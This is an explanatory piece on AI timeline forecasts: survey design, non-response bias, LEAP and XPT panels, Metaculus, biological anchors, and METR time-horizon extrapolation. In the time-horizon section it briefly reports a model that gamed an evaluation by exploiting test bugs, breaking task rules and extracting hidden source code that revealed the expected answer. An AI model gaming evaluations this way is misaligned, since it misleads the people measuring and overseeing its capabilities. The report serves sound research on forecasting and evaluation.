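Another panellist might be certain that progress will be moderate but expect 26% of his colleagues to misjudge it. Both would answer 26%, although the first sees a 20% chance of rapid progress and the second sees none.

The best answer also depends on how the institute scores the forecasts. It penalises the square of the error, so the first panellist's best answer is 26%. If it penalised the absolute size of the error, her best answer would be 10%, the share she expects in the more likely case.

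The institute asked this unusual question because it wants to know which forecasters are accurate, and in 2030 people may well disagree about which scenario came true. A vote of the panel will at least produce a number to score forecasts against. The institute also trusts the panel's collective judgement more than that of any single expert, who might call progress rapid whatever happens.

One of the report's authors at first defended presenting the answers as probabilities, but by early December the institute had changed the text. It now says the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say the rapid scenario matches best. The institute had also accepted a related criticism that the original summary left out the words "best matching". Those words matter because a panellist who expects progress to fall between the moderate and rapid scenarios may choose the rapid one without believing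 that AI will have cured any cancers.

The correction made the report accurate about the question, but it doesn't show what question panellists thought they were answering. The scenarios take up more than three pages, and a panellist could easily reach the end and enter their own probabilities. At least one later said he had done so. If most did, the original sentence may have been closer to their beliefs than the corrected one.

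Critics also complained that the slow scenario was too ambitious for the bottom of the scale, since panellists who expected even less progress had no separate option. The institute replied that "best matching" covers such cases, and that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. That disagreement is a problem because two panellists who choose the same scenario may have very different ideas of how far AI still has to go. But the institute was right that this was only one of 18 questions and that the report's main findings had other support.

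### What to ask about a headline figure

A reader who sees the claim "AI experts expect human-level AI by 2042" should first look for the full question and whatever respondents read just before it. "Human-level" could mean HLMI, FAOL or a system that outperforms the median worker at most tasks. The reader also needs to know whether respondents gave a year, a percentage or odds, and whether a reported percentage is a probability or a share of people. If respondents were predicting other people's opinions, the figure may not reflect their own.

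It also helps to check whether anyone has asked the same question in different words. AI Impacts deliberately does this and keeps the different versions in later rounds, which is how we know about the gap between HLMI and FAOL and about the higher answers to the question on losing control of AI. Some changes don't affect the answers, such as the extra example in the definition of safety research. A survey with only one version of each question may look more consistent than the ESPAI simply because nobody can compare its answers across wordings.

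Changes over time are easier to trust than single dates if the wording, the answer formats and the method of combining answers stayed the same. Between 2022 and 2024, the HLMI date moved 18 years earlier and the FAOL date 66 years earlier. Researchers therefore now expect both milestones sooner, but only the HLMI answers support the claim that they expect machines to outperform people in 2042.

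## Do the respondents represent the field?

Of the researchers AI Impacts invited, 83% did not respond in 2022, 85% in 2023 and 90% in 2024. If they worry less about AI than those who replied, the published figures overstate the field's concern. Sending more invitations would not solve this, because a larger sample would narrow the margin of error without removing any such bias.

The survey may over-represent researchers who worry about AI risk. AI Impacts acknowledges that the affiliations on its invitations connect it with the AI safety community, and a researcher who shares that community's worries has more reason to spend a quarter of an hour on the survey. When Grace (2024) presented the 2023 results on a discussion forum, in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a commenter called lilly objected that "many AI researchers just don’t seem too concerned about the risks posed by AI". Lilly argued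 that such people may not have opened the survey and would probably have answered differently. This impression came from conversations with two computer science professors, which is thin evidence about a whole field. But the pollsters still need some reason to think that the majority who didn't reply resemble the people who did.

### How AI Impacts recruits respondents

AI Impacts tries to limit how much people's views on AI affect whether they reply. For the 2023 round, according to Grace and colleagues, the team collected about 21,800 names from the six venues, found email addresses for 92% of them and wrote to each person separately. About 8% of the messages bounced, leaving 18,459 working addresses. Inviting people individually prevented a worried researcher from filling the sample with like-minded friends by sharing a link, as can happen when organisers advertise a survey on social media.

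The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Each person also got an announcement beforehand, at least four reminders, and an offer of $50 or an equivalent reward for about 16 minutes' work. The money matters because it appeals to people who have no interest in the subject. The team first tested the payment by offering $50 to a random 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. In 2022, AI Impacts had also usually offered money, and after some experimenting it settled on $50 for the final round.

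Recipients could tell who was asking, because the invitation named some of the organisers and linked to earlier rounds of the survey. In 2022 Grace tried sending it under different logos, including those of Oxford University, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on existential risk from AI. With each logo, 8–9% of people replied before the reminders went out. She concedes that this was not a careful experiment, because she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time. Even a careful comparison of response rates would have missed the most worrying possibility, that the logo affects which researchers reply. A logo that attracted a hundred researchers worried about AI and put off a hundred sceptics would not change the response rate.

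A 15% response rate is not low for a large online survey. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys by Hamilton, who found a median response rate of 26% but expected only about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. The 15% rate is therefore not a sign that AI Impacts ran the survey badly. But the comparison doesn't show that the sample is unbiased, because other large surveys may be biased too.

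### What the checks found

In 2023 the team drew random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, and looked up what it could about them from public sources.

| Group | How readily they replied | How those who replied differed |
|---|---|---|
| People working in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | same 5% median for extinction or disempowerment as academics |
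| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad |
| Authors with 1,000 or more citations | 69% of the overall rate | 59% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, against 58% of all respondents |
| People from Asia | 84% of the overall rate | expected HLMI 11 years earlier; 10% median for extinction or disempowerment, against 5% for Europe and North America |

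The last row shows answers from people who did their undergraduate studies in Asia. They made up about 39% of the respondents whose region AI Impacts could use for the HLMI forecast. If they replied at 84% of the overall rate, their proper share would be about 46%. Giving them that weight would bring the HLMI date forward by a little less than a year and slightly raise the estimates of risk. Women made up only about one in ten people in either sample, so their underrepresentation can't have changed the totals much.

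These corrections are small, and the one for Asia goes against the critics. But the check is weaker than it looks, because most of the characteristics the team compared had no significant association with people's answers. A sample can match the whole list on citations and career stage and still differ from it in opinion, which is what worries the critics.

A more direct test uses respondents' answers about how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. 10.3% chose "a great deal", which the survey described as having a particular interest in the subject. AI Impacts treats this as a rough upper limit on the share of respondents who belong to the AI safety community. The median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 9% among those who had thought about the subject "a lot" or "a great deal", and 5% among those who had thought about it "a little" or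 "very little". The median for all respondents was also 5%, so it is not being raised by those with a special interest in the topic.

(An appendix to the paper contains a much more dramatic comparison, in which 71% of those who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. This can't be right, because another table in the same appendix puts the median for people who had thought more at 5%.)

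This test cannot correct for sceptics who didn't respond. A researcher who has thought hard about AI risk and considers it nonsense may refuse to take part, much as Hubert Dreyfus declined Müller and Bostrom's survey. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link where they could explain why they hadn't taken part. Twelve did, and two of them feared that this kind of research would have bad effects, such as building support for slowing AI down or drawing attention away from present risks to long-term ones. AI Impacts doubts that as many as one in six of all non-respondents feel this way, but twelve answers are too few to tell.

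Compared with respondents to other organisers' polls, the ESPAI respondents do not look unusually pessimistic. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by The Generation Lab in which 72% of 216 computer science professors were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where AI will end up, and 17% were pessimistic. In the 2023 ESPAI, 68% thought good outcomes of HLMI more likely than bad ones. The questions are too different for a close comparison.

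### How much bias would change the result?

The worst-case effect of people starting the survey and giving up can be calculated. In 2023, 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. Suppose that 100 people begin and the five least concerned drop out. The 50th person from the bottom of the original group is now 45th of the remaining 95, so the true median is roughly the 47th percentile of the answers (AI Impacts says 47.5th). If the least concerned 5% of those who remain also skip the question, the true median is about the 45th percentile. The answer at both percentiles is still 5%, so drop-outs cannot explain the 2023 headline figure.

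The same defence does not work for 2022, when only 536 of the 738 respondents finished. The question about the long-run effect of HLMI got 559 answers. If the other 179 people were all less concerned than anyone who answered, the median for all 738 would be the 34th percentile of the answers given. That is above zero, since only a quarter of those who answered said 0%, but it could well be below 5%. The 2022 result therefore depends on the similar answers a year later for support.

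AI Impacts also argues from the 2023 completion rate that dislike of questions about extinction did not keep many researchers from taking the survey. If it had, AI Impacts reasons, more of those who started would have quit when they reached such a question. This argument has some merit, but people who have already spent ten minutes on a survey and will get $50 for finishing it have a good reason to continue.

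More people never started the survey than dropped out partway. In 2023, about 15,200 people, or 82% of those with working addresses, did not open it, and 492 of the 3,270 who did open it answered nothing. The calculation about drop-outs does not cover the people who never opened the survey. If all of them would have answered 0%, the true median would be 0%, so any useful bound on the true median requires an assumption about how much more likely worried people are to reply.

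Let *s* be the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, which was 57.8% in 2023. Let *k* be how many times as likely such people were to reply as everyone else. The true share among all the researchers contacted is then

p = s / (s + k(1 − s))

| Worried researchers' readiness to reply (*k*) | True share at 5% or more | True share at 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
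| 1 (no bias) | 58% | 38% |
| 1.37 | 50% | 33% |
| 2 | 41% | 27% |
| 3 | 31% | 21% |
| 5 | 21% | 14% |

The median is no longer 5% once *k* passes about 1.37, which would mean that about 17% of worried researchers answered the question and 12% of the others did. Such a difference would not be extraordinary, since authors with many citations, women and people in industry all had response rates that were lower than other groups' by at least as much. There is no obvious reason why opinions about AI should affect response rates less than those characteristics do.

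AI Impacts may be right that "massive bias" is unlikely, but a smaller bias would be enough to put the field's median below 5%. That median would probably still be 1%, 2% or 3%, because many people would have given those answers. Response bias is a much weaker explanation for the share of respondents who see a serious risk. Even if worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as others, a fifth of the field would still give an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance.

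Around 1,560 researchers in the 2023 survey put the chance of a catastrophe at 5% or more, and about 1,030 of them put it at 10% or more. Whatever the nonrespondents believe, these views are held by at least 8% and 6% of everyone with a working address, so it is false that nobody who works in AI worries about a catastrophe.

Changes in who replies can more easily distort comparisons between rounds. If researchers who put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more had become only 17% more likely to reply in 2024, relative to others, than they were a year earlier, their share of respondents would have risen from 47% to 51% without anybody changing their mind.

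A better test would be to raise the response rate by paying more. Grace suggests offering some randomly chosen people much more than $50 and seeing whether their answers differ. One proposal in the discussion of the 2023 results was to invite 4,000 people at random and offer each perhaps $100. If 40% accepted, the payments would total $160,000, not much more than the $139,000 AI Impacts would have spent if all 2,778 respondents in 2023 had taken their $50. The 1,600 replies would be better evidence of the field's views than 2,778 replies at a 15% response rate.

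### Are these the right experts?

Even a perfect sample would represent only the people who published at certain venues in a certain year. That group includes doctoral students with one accepted paper but leaves out engineers who train the largest models at companies that keep the work secret. In 2023 the median respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years.

Experience makes a modest difference. Among respondents with at least 10,000 citations, 56% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, close to the figure for the whole sample. Among those who had been in their field for 20 years or more, 48% did, so this group's median must be slightly below 5%, which is somewhat lower than the whole sample's but not negligible.

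Researchers at the frontier companies are a bigger gap. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts itself thinks the 2024 sample probably contains too few of them, because their employers publish less and less at these venues. If they also reply as rarely as other people in industry did in 2023, their share of the respondents is even smaller. The 5% median for industry in 2023 is weak evidence of their views, since "industry" also includes people who build fraud detectors for banks.

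It is hard to tell which way their answers would move the results. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research filmed with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, which he called absurdly high. But Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and it admits that the group is not representative and includes too many members of safety teams. AI Impacts avoids this kind of selection by writing to everyone on a list.

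People inside these companies see new models before anyone else, which is a good reason to want their forecasts, but they also have a financial interest in the technology. Mary Phuong, another interviewee, advised viewers to be suspicious of her because Google DeepMind pays her.

Selection also happens earlier, when people decide whether to enter the field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that expert surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. This is plausible, because someone who expects little from AI is unlikely to make a career of it. This bias would make the forecast dates too early. Its effect on estimates of catastrophe is less clear, since someone who expects very powerful machines may think both very good and very bad outcomes are more likely.

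These gaps matter less for a poll of researchers' opinions than for a forecast. The case for adding company researchers, economists and experienced forecasters is much stronger when the goal is an accurate date or probability.

### The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues

A 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues had about 4,250 respondents, 53% more than the 2023 ESPAI, and a response rate of 4%. AI Impacts, which ran the ESPAI, has compared the two surveys' methods. It says O'Donovan's team chose whom to survey in a way that outsiders can't easily check, apparently excluded 20% of the completed questionnaires, and does not seem to report any attempt to reduce or measure non-response bias. AI Impacts is not a neutral judge of a rival survey, and a 4% response rate implies roughly 100,000 invitations. Hamilton's analysis would lead us to expect a low response rate at that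 scale. Still, the ESPAI looks clearly stronger on this point.

This is almost certainly the University College London survey, mentioned earlier, in which only 3% of respondents named existential risk as their main concern. O'Donovan works at that university, and the number of respondents matches.

The two results are compatible, so the 3% is not proof that the ESPAI sample is full of unusually worried people. A researcher might be almost sure that AI will flood the internet with convincing lies within a few years, and also see a 5% chance that it will eventually lead to human extinction. If an open question asks what concerns her most, she will probably write "misinformation", which places her among the 97% in that survey. If AI Impacts asks her for the probability of extinction, she will answer 5%, which is the median response in ESPAI.

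The 3% is good evidence against a different claim, that extinction is what AI researchers worry about most. Although 96% did not reply, non-response is unlikely to explain such a low figure. For the true share to be 30%, people whose main worry is extinction would have to be about 14 times less likely to answer than their colleagues, and the usual suspicion is that they are more likely to answer.

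## What dates do other forecasters give?

The ESPAI includes few or no economists, company staff or experienced forecasters, but the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) includes many. Participants in forecasting tournaments and users of forecasting websites have also published dates for AGI, nearly all using their own definitions of it.

### Who sits on LEAP

The Forecasting Research Institute launched LEAP in June 2025 and plans to run it for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), its founding paper, says the monthly surveys are meant to map the full range of opinion among experts and the public. Each survey has a theme, such as robotics or security, and panellists explain their forecasts in writing. The institute also repeats some questions, which shows whether panellists have changed their minds.

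When LEAP launched, its experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy. Twenty of them worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The institute looks for people at the top of several fields, so a LEAP median does not represent the views of any one profession.

The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Most of the public group had been especially engaged participants in earlier studies. The institute weights the public's answers to match the US population and reports the three groups separately.

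The experts' profession seems to make little difference to their forecasts. In the first three waves, the institute made 408 comparisons between expert groups and found a statistically significant difference in 7.8% of them, when chance alone would produce about 5%. The public, by contrast, expected less progress than the experts in 71% of forecasts. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) exaggerates this gap. It says experts expect generative AI to assist with 80% of US work hours by 2030, but LEAP's median expert said 18%, compared with 10% for the public.

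### LEAP's date for AGI

In the wave of 20 April to 11 May 2026, AGI meant a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

A system could qualify without being able to lay a brick. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, panellists gave the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the year in which they expect this if it happens. The median expert answered 80% and 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also answered 80%, but with 2047 as the year. (A footnote in the institute's post describes AGI as beating "the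 top human performance", which is a higher standard. Panellists presumably saw the detailed version.)

The year 2050 applies only to futures in which the panel agrees before 2100. To remove this condition, we multiply by the probability that it will be met:

P(by year T) = 0.8 × P(by year T, given agreement before 2100)

| By | Given agreement before 2100 | Without the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
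| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

Without the condition, the median expert's forecast would reach 50% around 2057. This date is approximate because the calculation treats the medians of two questions as one person's answers and spreads the probability evenly between 2050 and 2065.

The condition can also make sceptics seem to expect AGI soon. A panellist might give AGI a 5% chance this century but think it would arrive by 2035 if current methods worked. Her conditional date of 2035 would pull the group's date earlier, even though she is more sceptical than almost anyone else.

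The panel's vote has the opposite effect, because the forecast date is when the panel agrees that a system qualifies, which could be well after the system first exists. If a qualifying system existed in 2045, panellists might still need years to be convinced that it beat top professionals in every occupation.

LEAP has also asked a question closer to transformative AI, using the Technological Richter Scale, on which the writer Nate Silver ranks technologies by their effect on society. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. In the same wave, experts gave AI an average chance of 35% of reaching level 9 or 10 by 2040, and superforecasters gave it about 32%. The experts' figure is well above the roughly 20% they gave AGI by 2039. The first figure is a mean and the second comes from medians, but some experts apparently think that AI could change society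 as much as farming did before it meets LEAP's definition of AGI.

The institute did not report when members of the public expect AGI. The nearest comparison is a forecast of when an AI model will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, as measured by the research organisation METR. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

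The next two waves covered AI's risks (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026) and its benefits (*Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*). The institute reported no new AGI date from either, so its latest figures are still those from spring 2026.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the institute brought experts and superforecasters together in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI timelines with the institute, reports that 169 forecasters spent four months on questions about catastrophes and the technologies that might cause them. They worked through four stages of discussion, and each team summarised its members' main arguments. The institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. ESPAI respondents don't discuss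 the questions with each other, and they aren't rewarded for accuracy.

One question concerned the first single AI system able to do all of the following:

- reliably pass a two-hour "adversarial" Turing test, in which the judges try hard to tell the machine from a person;
- answer questions competently across many fields;
- solve programming problems of the kind set in job interviews;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in the equivalent of 100 hours of play or less.

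The superforecasters' median date was 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. The experts' median was 2046, with an interval from 2029 to 2097. Only 32 to 34 superforecasters and 23 or 24 experts answered, about a third of the participants.

Another question left the decision to one person, the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The forecasters estimated the probability that he would affirm that AGI exists.

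| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| Experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |

The two groups' forecasts did not converge after four months of argument, and they disagreed more about AI than about any other topic in the tournament. The teams' summaries partly explain why. Forecasters with early dates mostly projected from the latest models, and some believed that larger models would be enough, without any new theory. Those with later dates pointed to about 75 years of failed optimistic predictions about AI, or thought that current methods would hit a limit. The forecasters stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

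### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts, has two long-running questions about AGI. The easier one, on "weakly general AI", requires a single system that can pass a simpler Turing test, score 90% on a test of common-sense language understanding, outscore three-quarters of students on the SAT mathematics exam and learn *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours. The harder one, on the first "general AI system", requires a system that can pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with images and sound, score highly on academic and programming questions, and control a robot well enough to assemble a detailed model car.

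At the end of October 2022, according to Hadshar, the median Metaculus forecast was 2028 for the easier question, about weakly general AI, and 2040 for the harder one. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus listed August 2028 and October 2032, with about 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters respectively. The forecast for the harder milestone had moved about eight years earlier, while the one for the easier milestone had barely changed. The date for weakly general AI may partly reflect how long it will take for someone to run all the required tests on one system.

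The date for the harder question has moved both earlier and later. ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026) says that a surge of enthusiasm shortened forecasts after OpenAI released its o1 and o3 models in late 2024 and early 2025, but that Metaculus's date had since moved later, to about November 2033. By July 2026 the date was 13 months earlier than that.

The 2033 date in TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) comes from Metaculus, where forecasters don't have to be experts. The article describes it as a "median expert estimate" that fell from the 2060s, but the estimate from researchers in the ESPAI moved from 2061 to 2042.

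### Smaller groups and individuals

The AI Futures Project, whose staff wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, runs a yearly forecasting survey that anyone can fill in. It defines "human-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) as AIs being better than humans at every cognitive task, which leaves out both physical work and cost. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the invitation to the 2026 survey, gives a median forecast of 2030 from the 2025 round, which had 413 people on its leaderboard. People who seek out a survey by a group known for short timelines probably have shorter timelines than most.

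The AI Futures Project points out that the 2025 forecasters were about right on benchmark scores, which "naively" suggests that HLMI is on track for 2030. However, it found that those who expected HLMI after 2030 were about as accurate as the rest, so the forecasters' accuracy is little help in choosing between the dates.

In January 2026, Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters with a strong competitive record, gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2041, according to ABC Money. Three years earlier, it had given a 31% chance by 2030 and a 63% chance by 2050, which implies a median of about 2042. It then defined AGI as a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a human in the top 5% who could consult experts. If the team still uses that definition, its date has hardly changed.

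Some forecasts don't define what they predict. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, published in October, ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone could score this prediction a year later, since the report doesn't define AGI.

*My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2034. It separately gives a 50% chance that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs less than ten years after AGI arrives.

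### The dates side by side

| Group | What must exist | Date asked | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI researchers | HLMI: machines do every task better and more cheaply | December 2024 | 2042 |
| ESPAI researchers | FAOL: the same for every occupation | December 2024 | 2098 |
| LEAP experts | AGI: beats top professionals in non-physical work, and most panellists agree | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
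| LEAP superforecasters | the same | April–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
| XPT experts | one system passes a hard Turing test, answers questions, programs and learns an Atari game | October 2022 | 2046 |
| XPT superforecasters | the same | October 2022 | 2060 |
| Metaculus users | "general AI": hard Turing test, academic questions, programming and a model car | October 2022 | 2040 |
| Metaculus users | the same | July 2026 | October 2032 |
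| Metaculus users | "weakly general AI": easier Turing test, language, mathematics and an Atari game | October 2022 | 2028 |
| Metaculus users | the same | July 2026 | August 2028 |
| AI Futures survey | AIs better than humans at every cognitive task | 2025 | 2030 |
| Samotsvety | AGI: Turing test against a top-5% human (2023 definition) | January 2026 | 2041 |

### Why the dates differ

The same group can give very different dates depending on how AGI is defined. The dates from Metaculus's two AGI questions were 12 years apart in 2022, and the ESPAI's HLMI and FAOL dates were 56 years apart in 2024. After the XPT, the institute asked participants about AGI again, this time defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or has a comparable effect. The median superforecaster gave this a 13% chance by 2070. During the tournament, superforecasters had given a 21% chance that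 Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. The comparison isn't exact, because the follow-up survey offered no rewards and many more superforecasters answered it, but the stricter definition very likely explains much of the drop.

However, a stricter definition can't explain why LEAP's experts gave a later date (2050) than the ESPAI's researchers, because LEAP's AGI need not do physical work, can fail at a tenth of the tasks and can cost five times as much as a person. LEAP also asked 16 months later, after a period in which the ESPAI date had been falling, and the condition in its question makes the date earlier. These differences should have put LEAP's date well before 2042.

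LEAP's experts may be more sceptical than the ESPAI's researchers. The wording may also have made LEAP's date later, because its definition refers to "every" non-physical occupation, and in the ESPAI a question about occupations produced a much later date than one about tasks. Requiring a majority of the panel to agree would also push the date later.

The clearest evidence that forecasts depend on who is asked comes from October 2022. XPT superforecasters and experts answered the same question under the same rules, and their medians were 14 years apart. Metaculus users at that time expected a harder milestone, which required the system to handle a robot, by 2040. The superforecasters' date was 2060, 20 years later, although their question had no robot requirement.

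But the difference between superforecasters and experts is not consistent. In LEAP, the superforecasters' AGI date is three years earlier than the experts', even though *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the panel's experts tend to expect more progress when the two groups disagree. Neither group has a clearly better track record. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that they did about equally well overall on short-term questions, while Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that superforecasters underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts did.

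The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same 264 experts and superforecasters in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026 to place AI's likely impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale. Over those nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most individuals hardly changed their forecasts, though 15% raised them by more than a level and 11% lowered them by that much. Because the same people answered both times, the modest rise in the averages can't be due to new people joining the panel.

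Older forecasts are therefore weaker evidence of current opinion. The XPT's 2060 forecast predates ChatGPT, and even LEAP's 2050 forecast may be out of date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi describes many people shortening their timelines after a METR report. Thezvi thinks most of them should have done so months earlier and some are now overreacting. Thezvi puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. This milestone also differs from LEAP's AGI, since a system could automate AI research before it could outperform the best lawyers and accountants.

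## How are timelines forecast without a survey?

Forecasters can also build a model. Most models of AI timelines start from a measurable quantity, such as the computation used to train a system or the length of the tasks it can complete. The forecaster projects this quantity forward and works out when it will reach the level that the milestone seems to need. That level is still a matter of judgement, but critics can change any of the model's assumptions and see how the date changes, which they can't do with a survey answer that gives only a date.

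### Biological anchors

For several years the best-known forecasting model was in Ajeya Cotra's draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much computation training a transformative system would take, and then when someone would be able and willing to pay for it.

Nobody knew how much computation that was, so Cotra took reference points, or "anchors", from biology. If a human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, a 30-year-old, who has lived for roughly 10^9 seconds, has needed about 10^24 operations to learn what they know. At the high end, Cotra put the computation done by all nervous systems over the course of evolution at about 10^41 operations. She gave most weight to anchors in between. For these, she assumed a neural network that does roughly as much computation per second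 as a brain, and used results from machine learning to estimate how much training it would need. The estimate depends heavily on whether the network can learn from tasks that take seconds or needs much longer ones.

Cotra then projected how much computation developers could afford. She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years from $1 billion in 2025, up to a limit set by the size of the economy. Together, these trends increase what developers can afford, relative to what is required, about tenfold every two and a half years. Two people whose estimates of the requirement differ by a factor of a thousand therefore differ by only seven or eight years about the date, as long as spending can keep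 growing.

The model gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2052. In 2022 Cotra moved her own median to 2040, because she had come to think that a system able to automate AI research would be enough and that networks could probably learn more from short tasks than she had assumed.

The biological comparison is the weakest part of the model, since a neural network may need far more or far less training than a brain to learn the same thing. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra, who now works at METR, as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". "Naively" is an important qualification, but she now argues from the measured pace of AI research, without estimating how much a brain computes.

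### Extrapolating the time horizon

METR's *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR times people on a set of software tasks, has the system attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and b determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the formula gives 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that METR gets the 80% horizon from the same curve, and that it is always much shorter than the 50% horizon. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, METR put the 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, and the 80% horizon was about four hours.

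To turn this into a forecast, we assume that the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate. If the doubling time is d, the wait until the horizon grows from h to some target H is

wait = d × log₂(H/h)

A working month is about 167 hours. From 16 hours, that is log₂(167/16), or about 3.4 doublings.

| Starting horizon | Doublings to 167 hours | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 196 days |
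|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (50% success) | 3.4 | 10 months | 13.5 months | 22 months |
| 4 hours (80% success) | 5.4 | 16 months | 21.5 months | 35 months |

Counting from early 2026, the top row gives dates between about the start of 2027 and the start of 2028. METR's data gives a doubling time of 89 days when the line is fitted to models released since 2024, and 196 days when it goes back to 2019. The data alone can't settle whether the recent models show a lasting change of pace, so forecasters have to make that judgment.

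The starting point is uncertain too. METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable because its tasks are too short to measure them well. According to Metavert, the January 2026 version of the test had only 31 tasks that would take a person at least eight hours. If the true horizon was already 32 hours, the wait would be one doubling shorter. Cheating also makes the horizon harder to measure. When METR (2026) began measuring the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it found that the result depended heavily on how it counted runs in which the model exploited bugs in the test or broke the task's rules. In one run, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

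The target is also less impressive than "a month of work" suggests, because a system with a 50% horizon of 167 hours fails at half of the month-long tasks. Few employers would accept that failure rate. Requiring 80% success pushes the forecast date back by eight months, assuming the four-month doubling time. Even then, the forecast only covers benchmark tasks, which have clear instructions and answers that somebody can check. A software engineer's month also includes finding out what a client wants and noticing mistakes in earlier plans.

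### How the AI Futures Project combines several trends

The AI Futures Project uses the time horizon as one input to a larger model. The first milestone in the model is the *Automated Coder*, an AI good enough that the leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model estimates how much *effective compute* (computation adjusted for better algorithms) such a system needs and when a company will have that much. This is close to Cotra's method, but it bases the estimate of required compute on measured AI skills instead of biology.

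The time horizon an Automated Coder would need is hard to estimate. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had cut his requirement from an 80% horizon of three years to one of one year, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He had also shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. At that rate, the lower requirement alone brings the milestone about six months closer. Together with new data, the two changes moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

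In August the project added two other ways to estimate the requirement, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe. The authors prefer the one based on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so their simple version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The quantity then has to grow from 1 to 19:

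log₂(19/1) × 5 months = 4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

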